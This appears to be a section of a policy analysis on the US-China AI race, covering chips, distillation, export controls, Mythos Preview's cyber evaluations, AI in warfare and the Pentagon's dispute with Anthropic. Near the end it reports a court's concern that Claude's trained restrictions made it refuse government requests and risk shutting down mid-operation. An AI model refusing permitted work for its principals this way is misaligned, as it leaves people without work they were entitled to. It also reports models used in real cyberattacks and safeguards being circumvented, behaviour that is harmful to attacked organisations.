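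Release dates probably understate the American lead, because companies finish models before they release them. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a LessWrong post, puts the gap between released models at less than two months in April 2026, but raises the estimate to about six months because Anthropic already had its much stronger Mythos model in February. Chinese companies may also hold models back, but the post guesses that Moonshot released its April model within a couple of weeks of finishing it.

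### Chips

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* bases these shares on customs records and production data. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than half as many as Google owned.

National shares show where the chips are, which is not always where their users are. American data centres serve customers worldwide, and Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. Ownership figures have a similar weakness because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out, most frontier developers use chips that belong to someone else.

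The gap in new production is much wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Nvidia chip is also about seven times as powerful on paper. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. At the top of the uncertainty range, the figure would be 6%.

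Huawei's main problem in 2026 is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. It has used foreign stockpiles, smuggled memory and a slower substitute. If it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by then, but Huawei will still be unable to make transistors as small as Nvidia's. Its chips will probably remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

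This comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, but also the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. It probably overstates Huawei's strength in training, because Huawei's less mature software gets less out of each chip. It may understate Huawei's strength in running finished models, where memory bandwidth often matters more than processor speed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best 2026 chip offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's.

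How a country divides its chips also matters. China's 2 million H100-equivalents were slightly more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025, so a single national project with all of them could have matched one leading American company. AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes something similar. Its Chinese project uses 10% of the world's compute and its American leader uses 15% to 20%, a far smaller gap than seven to one.

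*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Having so many companies makes it less likely that one company's failure would set China back, but it also spreads a small supply of chips thinly.

### Use

There is no good measure of how much each country uses AI. Microsoft's ranking, which put the United States 24th, counts the people who use AI, not how much they use it. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI. But revenue understates Chinese use, because Chinese companies charge less and anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. DW describes Chinese companies putting "good enough" open models into businesses, government offices and devices.

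American companies also use these models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the trend, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies chose Chinese models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

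The report is evidence that businesses often don't need the best model. If a model several months behind the frontier is good enough for Airbnb, a lead of several months won't make much difference to that part of the economy. The report doesn't show that America is behind in adoption, because a company that runs a Chinese model is still adopting AI. China also can't switch off a model that someone has already downloaded, though the model might contain hidden flaws.

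### How the lead leaks

American labs lose part of their lead through distillation. Anthropic describes Chinese companies using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher who said distillation saved Chinese labs from having to build their own data pipelines.

People disagree about how much Chinese companies gain from training on American models, which is called distillation. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this, but that analysts told Fortune it is not the only explanation for China's progress. Chinese companies have also become very efficient. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenges the idea that Chinese labs advance just by learning from American ones. The Decoder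 suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 does better on ordinary benchmarks than on the hardest cyber tasks.

A company that relied only on distillation would always be some months behind the American models, because it can copy a model's answers only after that model is available, and it then needs time to train and release its own.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had also brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. One clue is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. American prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

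Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI explains that this is generally legal because US controls mostly cover selling chips, not renting time on them. The US government has also loosened its rules on sales. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, it announced in December 2025 that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever approved for export there.

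Publishing a model's weights gives everyone its abilities at once. Published weights currently help other countries and American start-ups more than they help China, because the best open models are Chinese. Theft would be a much more serious leak for the United States, because a stolen copy of an unreleased American model would eliminate the American lead in models in one day.

Falling training costs would help a follower even without any of these leaks. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, matching a seven-month-old model costs less than half as much as training the original did. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla report that found Chinese open-weight models drastically cheaper to use as well. The savings are smaller compared with new American models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per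 task, about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 at $1.80 but only slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04.

### What a shortage of chips costs in months

China's chip supply gives a rough estimate of how far behind it should be. Suppose training becomes four times as efficient each year, as Amodei guessed, and each country's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds new AI computing capacity has been growing. The effective compute behind the best models then grows tenfold a year, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would be one year behind. More generally, a follower with one Nth of the chips would be log₁₀(N) years behind.

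| Leader's advantage in chips | Follower's lag |
|---|---|
| 4-fold | 7 months |
| 7-fold | 10 months |
| 11-fold | 12 to 13 months |
| 25-fold | 17 months |
| 100-fold | 24 months |

If both countries know the same training methods and devote the same share of their chips to their best model, China should be about ten months behind, a few months more than most measurements show. Rented chips and distillation could easily explain the difference.

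The table also suggests that smuggling matters less than its scale implies. If a third of the chips in China are smuggled, losing them would widen the American advantage from seven-fold to about 11-fold but set China back only about two more months.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic believes much more than two months is at stake. In its May 2026 policy paper, it describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, Washington has tightened chip controls, stopped most smuggling and distillation, and restricted Chinese use of data centres abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When American companies release a much better model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

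In the other version, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China's faster adoption of AI more than makes up for the gap. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, and offer cheap models that are good enough for most customers.

Anthropic's main argument for acting early is that an advantage in compute compounds. A company with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds more ways to train models efficiently and can then do more with each chip. Anthropic expects this loop to tighten as AI does more of the research. It cites an estimate that if America strengthened the controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

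By the calculation above, an 11-fold advantage would produce a lead of just over 12 months, the bottom of Anthropic's range. A lead of 24 months would take closer to a 100-fold advantage. That is conceivable, since Huawei's output might be only 1% of Nvidia's if it had to rely on Chinese memory. A country's stock of chips also soon comes to resemble its recent production, because if production keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, more than 80% of the chips in use at any time will be less than two years old. But for the advantage to reach 100-fold, the controls would have to be almost perfect, and Chinese companies would have to stop renting chips abroad.

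There is little evidence so far that the lead compounds. America has had far more chips than China since 2023, but its lead in models has fluctuated around seven months without growing steadily. Anthropic can reply that the leaks hid the effect, and that AI has only recently begun to do much of the research. The Council on Foreign Relations also thinks the gap may now be widening because AI is doing more of the research. Kimi K3, which appeared three months after the Council wrote this, is evidence against a widening gap.

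Higher American investment could make the chip gap last. Caixin Global puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, and King's College London puts it at about 12 times China's. The Chinese government makes up part of the difference with a new venture fund worth about $138 billion, but the fund has to cover chips, quantum computing and other technologies as well as AI.

### Whether chip controls backfire

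Critics of the export controls argue that they force China to build its own chip industry sooner. Some evidence supports this. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper, and Epoch AI attributes this to a pause in Nvidia's official exports after Washington tightened the controls. The consultancy Futurum calculates in *Escape Velocity* that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips grew almost 14-fold between late 2023 and late 2025. It expects China to stop depending on foreign suppliers of AI processors in 2027 or 2028.

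The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei is short of manufacturing capacity, not customers, because controls on chip-making equipment limit how many chips it can produce. It adds that Beijing would reserve part of the market for Chinese companies even if Nvidia could sell freely. This seems right for the next few years, since more demand does not produce many more chips when factories already can't meet it. Even if China made every chip it uses, it could still have far fewer than America.

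The critics' case is stronger for the 2030s. Epoch AI expects China to have its own advanced lithography machines only after 2030, and Huawei plans to start stacking layers of processor circuits in its AI chips in 2030. Controls that give China more reason to invest in these technologies could eventually shorten the American lead. That is a greater concern if powerful AI arrives in 2040 than if it arrives within two years.

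A shortage of chips may also make Chinese engineers more inventive. SemiAnalysis describes how they have changed the way they run models to get more out of the chips they have. But it also reports that Huawei's chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. American companies can also copy any efficient methods that Chinese companies publish and apply them to many more chips.

### What Chinese officials and companies say

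China's state media stress how small the gap is. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October, the lowest on record, and reported that many Chinese developers were now matching DeepSeek's advances. According to TechCentral, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily that there was "no need to worry" about American restrictions because Huawei could match its rivals by connecting many weaker chips.

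Ren is partly right. One of Huawei's systems links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, and Epoch AI thinks linking chips is arguably where Huawei competes best. But Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, so using five times as many in each system limits how many systems it can build.

Anthropic cites executives at leading Chinese labs who are more worried. They fear that a lack of compute will leave them further behind, and one called the effect of access to American chips "huge, really huge". These quotations support Anthropic's case, and executives who want more chips have a reason to exaggerate the shortage. But they also know best how the shortage affects their work, and their statements contradict their own government.

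The Chinese government now also wants to restrict exports. In October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

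The proposal suggests that Beijing sees some Chinese AI as worth protecting, since a government that thought its companies were only copying American models would have little reason to propose this. Beijing may also want something to bargain with. If the final rules discourage Chinese companies from publishing weights, American start-ups will lose a source of cheap models. Anthropic reports that Chinese labs were already starting to keep their best models private.

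### Seven months and three years

In December 2025, China's best models scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, similar to the best American models of that spring. The losing country in Amodei's argument is three years behind. If China had been that far behind, its best model would have been about as good as GPT-4, which came out a little less than three years before GPT-5.2 and scored 126.

Even in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, America leads China by only one to two years, so the policies that Amodei's company recommends would probably not produce his three-year gap by then. Today, China is three or more years behind only in the quality of its chips.

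A shorter lead could have the same effect if progress sped up. At five times the present pace, seven months of progress would equal about three years of progress now. A two-year lead would require only one and a half times the present pace.

But the lag might not stay at seven months. Suppose effective compute grew 100-fold a year instead of tenfold, because AI was finding better training methods. If both countries had those methods, a follower with a tenth of the chips would be six months behind instead of 12. The gap in ability would be the same as before, because each month would bring twice as much progress.

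Faster progress widens the American lead only if American companies keep their new methods to themselves. Until now, many methods have spread through published research, employees who change jobs and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Methods developed by AI inside one company's data centres might leak less, and rivals can't distil a model that the company never offers to customers. But a company that held back its best models for long would give up much of the revenue that pays for its chips.

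## What frontier AI has changed so far in cyber operations, war and output

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its best model, but gave access to about 50 organisations instead of the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two months later Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are now tools of national strategic consequence. For some months American organisations had such a model and Chinese ones did not, so that period is the best test so far of how much a lead in AI benefits a country.

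### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries much of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also had the model search more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Security researchers, mostly from outside Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those rated serious. About 91% were real, but the model had overrated the severity of nearly a third of the real ones.

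The clearest before-and-after figures come from the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mythos Preview found nearly three-quarters of the bugs fixed in April, with 271 fixed in one release and about 37 in others. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. One such bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the browser has several layers of protection. Mozilla's engineers also saw many of the AI's attempts fail against a defence they had added earlier.

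The rise had begun before Mythos. Mozilla had already built a system that used Claude Opus 4.6, a commercially available model, to look for bugs and confirm each one with a working test. To use Mythos, a better model, Mozilla only had to swap it into that system.

That makes it hard to say how much of the jump came from the model itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure of the model's lead in finding flaws, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same bugs on that budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had already tried several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false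 alarms.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. But nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

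### How soon other models caught up

OpenAI came close to Mythos Preview much sooner than the 6 to 18 months Anthropic had expected. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same simulated attack in 2 of 10 tries, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic's model was still better at the hardest work. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 tries and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

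OpenAI's progress reduced Anthropic's lead but not America's. China's best result came from Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished the simulated attack once in 10 tries.

| Model | Complete attacks in 10 tries | Average steps reached, of 32 |
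|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested (April) | 3 | 22 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 1 | 17 |
| Best American models as of July | 6 or 7 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed about as many steps on average as a five-month-old American model. The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a browser-engine test. Kimi K3 could not complete the test's hardest levels, while the best American models completed them in about 20 of 41 cases.

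AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. Open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a frontier model can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months behind can complete tasks about a third to a half as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend, so the gap in task length was probably larger for a while.

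Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that freely available models are already so useful to attackers that nobody can restrict these abilities to friendly users. That seems right in the long run, but a lead of a few months may still be useful if defenders can use it to repair the most dangerous flaws.

### Whether attackers or defenders gained

Defenders could not repair software flaws nearly as fast as they found them. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. More fixes were probably coming soon, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Mozilla, which has a paid staff, needed code from over 100 people to fix the flaws on its own list.

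In June, Anthropic offered access to Claude Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counts about 1,500 disclosures of serious vulnerabilities from notable organisations that month, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

Attackers have exploited flaws at a far lower rate. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) used data from the security company VulnCheck to compare the first half of 2026 with the previous six months. Published flaws rose by 45%, but newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general.

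In Garrity's figures, the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, which is worse for defenders. Part of that fall may be a side effect of the surge in new flaws, since a larger share of the flaws available to attackers are now recent. The number exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200 per half-year.

Attackers are using AI, and the security company Recorded Future (2026) judged that in the first half of the year most of them were adding it to methods they already had. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move towards "industrial-scale" use, and Google thought it might have stopped one attacker who planned to use an exploit widely. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes,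 an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) reported that by November Google had seen state-backed groups and criminals use teams of AI agents in real attacks.

On this evidence, defenders gained more than attackers in the first few months, as Garrity also concludes. But his data cover only detected attacks, so they would not include a spy agency that used AI to find a flaw and then exploited it unnoticed.

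### What the head start was worth to America

Other countries shared most of the benefit with America. A safer Firefox protects users in Beijing as much as users in Boston, and Chinese companies run much of the same open-source software as American ones. A country gains on its rival only if it repairs systems that the rival does not use, or finds flaws and keeps them to itself.

There is some evidence of the first kind. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* that tests with Mythos Preview found flaws in secret American government systems. Repairing those flaws helps only the United States. Evidence of the second kind would be secret, so its absence from the public record means little.

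Anthropic says that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. It quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote that the other side had "mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun" while China was still sharpening swords. Anthropic is probably right that China would have used the model this way. But American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, using older methods. A better model would have added to an ability China already had, but it's unclear by how much.

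Having the best model also does not stop a rival from using it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Restricting Mythos Preview to selected partners made such use much harder, but it also delayed access for everyone else who had software to fix.

### Drones in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have used AI in combat on a large scale, but much of it is simple software that runs on a small computer inside a drone. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot just before impact. AI guidance lets the drone follow the target by itself for the last part of the flight.

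Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in March 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs between one and two drones per hit instead of about seven. This large gain in effectiveness did not require anything close to a frontier model.

Ukraine's advantage from AI guidance did not last long. Russia also put AI guidance in its drones, and Ukraine's military intelligence found an American Nvidia computer in one of them. Russian forces had meanwhile found a way round jamming that needs no AI, by flying drones that unwind a long fibre-optic cable behind them, and Ukraine copied this method.

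Drones have changed how Russia and Ukraine fight. Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated in early 2025 that small drones caused 60–70% of the damage to Russian equipment, though human pilots flew most of them all the way to the target. Neither side can easily gather troops near the front without being seen, which is probably one reason Russia took less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025, with enormous loss of life. So far drones seem to have helped whichever side is defending, and a small lead in guiding them has not been decisive.

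### Faster targeting in Venezuela and Iran

American forces reportedly used a frontier model in at least two operations in early 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that they used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, though it's unclear what the model did. The Washington Post reported that before the United States attacked Iran on 28 February, the Maven system, running Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

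Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, said in March that AI tools were doing some work in seconds that had taken hours or days, and that people still made the final decision to fire. His command said it had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

In 2024 Emelia Probasco of CSET described exercises in which about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the output of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If that held in a real war, each soldier would do the work of roughly 100 of the 2003 staff.

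This doesn't mean the force as a whole became 100 times as effective, because aircraft and missiles still had to reach the targets. Before the war, the United States had been buying fewer than 100 Tomahawk cruise missiles a year, and an army that can pick 1,000 targets a day runs out of its best missiles sooner. Speed also doesn't correct bad information. The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry blamed outdated targeting data for an American strike on an Iranian girls' school, though it's unclear whether AI helped choose the target.

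The effect on the outcome is even harder to find. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, but Iran kept firing missiles and drones for weeks, and most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. American and Israeli aircraft would have controlled the sky without Claude, as they largely did when the two countries bombed Iran in June 2025. AI probably let the United States hit more targets in the first few days, but it is unclear whether that brought the country closer to its goals in the war.

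### Growth and productivity in 2026

If AI were already making the leading country much richer, American output should show it. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). That is fast for a rich country, but it is a single quarter's growth of about 1.1%, annualized. Axios attributed the upward revision of the figure to AI-driven business investment, along with consumer spending.

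By a rough calculation, data centre construction by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could have added at most about one percentage point to American growth in 2026. The four companies planned to invest up to about $740 billion that year, based on the company plans in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The increase of $330 billion is about 1% of American output.

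The true contribution was probably well below that. Some of the money goes to data centres in other countries, and much of the rest buys chips made in Taiwan. Statisticians count imported equipment as investment but subtract it as an import, so it adds nothing to American output until somebody uses it. The immediate benefit goes to Taiwan, whose economy grew by more than 8% in 2025, largely because of demand for AI hardware, though no Taiwanese company has a frontier model.

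Output per hour of work is a better sign than total output of whether AI is making people more productive, because building a data centre raises total output even if the AI inside turns out to be useless. US output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). That is almost exactly the average since 1947. Growth was closer to 3% during the internet boom, from about 1995 to 2004.

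China was behind the United States in AI, but its economy officially grew by 5% in 2025, while the US economy grew by just over 2%. Chinese growth figures are contested, and the research firm Rhodium Group estimated the true rate at between 2.5% and 3%, which is still slightly faster than US growth. This is very weak evidence about AI, because China is much poorer per person and has more room to catch up, while a property slump is holding it back.

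These figures fit the forecasts of economists who expect AI to raise growth only slightly, and they fit a coming explosion in growth almost as well. If AI now adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth and its contribution doubles every year, it would add 0.6 points next year and 4.8 points four years from now. If its contribution rises slowly instead, it might add only 0.4 points four years from now. Both cases look the same in 2026, and 0.3 points is small enough to be lost among the usual data revisions and business-cycle swings.

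Computers once posed the same puzzle. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth picked up about eight years later, then slowed again after another ten. No one could have predicted either change from the 1987 figures.

Firms may also look less productive while learning to use a new technology. They pay people to reorganise their work, test new systems and clean up data, and national accounts mostly record this as a cost, although it is an investment. Measured growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the investment raises output. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the "productivity J-curve". It could explain some of the gains missing in 2026, but people could also use it as an excuse if the gains never came.

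Some of what matters for national power will never show up in measured output. Firefox is free, so 423 security fixes in one month add almost nothing to it. A missile's value in the national accounts also does not rise when AI helps to aim it.

### AI that still needs people to finish the work

All of this evidence comes from AI much less capable than Amodei's country of geniuses. Mythos Preview could find flaws much faster than people could check and fix them. A model that could also write, test and install reliable fixes would remove that delay, and AI that could run a missile factory would ease the shortage of missiles. The main limits in 2026 may no longer be the main ones in 2030. Some limits would remain however capable the AI was, such as the time it takes to build the factory.

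The evidence from wars also comes mainly from people with a stake in it. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in trucks and claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and perhaps 10 destroyed. Ukraine also said that some of the drones switched to AI guidance when they lost their signal, a claim outsiders cannot easily check. Armies and their suppliers have similar reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet about what AI did in Iran.

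No two close rivals with a large gap in AI between them have fought, which is the contest Amodei describes. The United States was far ahead of Iran in AI, but also in aircraft, satellites and money, so it would have been the stronger side anyway. Russia and Ukraine are much better matched, but neither has a large lead in AI. The closest case is that the United States and China constantly spy on each other's computer networks, but both governments keep the results secret.

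## Whether a government could command an AI workforce

Private companies own the leading American models, although Amodei wrote of "a nation that possesses powerful AI". A government that wants ten million AI geniuses to design weapons needs a company to agree and then to get its AI to do the work as intended, and both steps caused problems in 2026.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to drop these limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

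The next day Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of its contracts. A day after that, the United States attacked Iran using a targeting system that ran Claude. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received the designation before. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by wanting the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

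Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts disagreed about them. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she observed the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which was hard to reconcile with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company.

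On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also argued about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation already under way. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The third judge, Karen Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

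Both rulings can stand, because they concern separate decisions under separate laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but those contractors can use Claude for other customers. This may change, because on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

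The courts disagreed about Hegseth's motives, but neither ruled that he could make Anthropic supply Claude for autonomous weapons. He could only punish the company, and doing so left the armed forces without one of the country's best models. Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could have achieved the same result by not buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

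The punishment may work better on other companies. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The industry group CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk. A company that relies on government contracts might now accept terms that Anthropic refused, while another might avoid military work because of the risk.

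The Pentagon could do without Claude because OpenAI and other American companies sell models that are nearly as good. If a single company were three years ahead of everyone, the government could not change suppliers without giving up the lead. So a company could bargain hardest with its own government in the same scenario where AI would be most decisive.

A government in that position would probably try to commandeer any AI labor it could not buy. American companies stopped making civilian cars in February 1942, just over two months after Pearl Harbor, and switched their factories to tanks and aircraft. An AI workforce would need much less retooling, since the same chips can do civilian or military work. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets a president require companies to fill some government orders before their other orders. It is much less clear that a president could use the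 act to make a company retrain a model to accept work the model now refuses.

Katsas raised a related difficulty in May, when he said AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". A navy can inspect a ship on delivery and then use it for 30 years, but the Pentagon would have to trust its AI supplier again with every new model. The alternative would be to seize the company and keep its researchers working, but the government can't easily force engineers to have good ideas.

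### The models that disappeared for 19 days

The Commerce Department showed in June that the government can stop a model much more easily than it can direct one. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, Politico, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House two days later that people could get around Fable's safeguards. The administration had asked Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, for feedback. Senior officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

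They then turned to export controls. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department told Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, and the models returned on 1 July.

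Nineteen days is about 9% of a seven-month lead. The actual loss was smaller, because Anthropic still had the models and could presumably keep developing them. But American customers lost access along with foreign ones, and a longer ban on foreign staff could have slowed research, since American AI companies recruit worldwide. The order let the government stop everyone from using Mythos 5, but it didn't give the government AI workers of its own or the power to direct ten million copies of the model.

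The government has since gained more influence over model releases. A June executive order set up a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, though the administration had not published the framework by mid-October.

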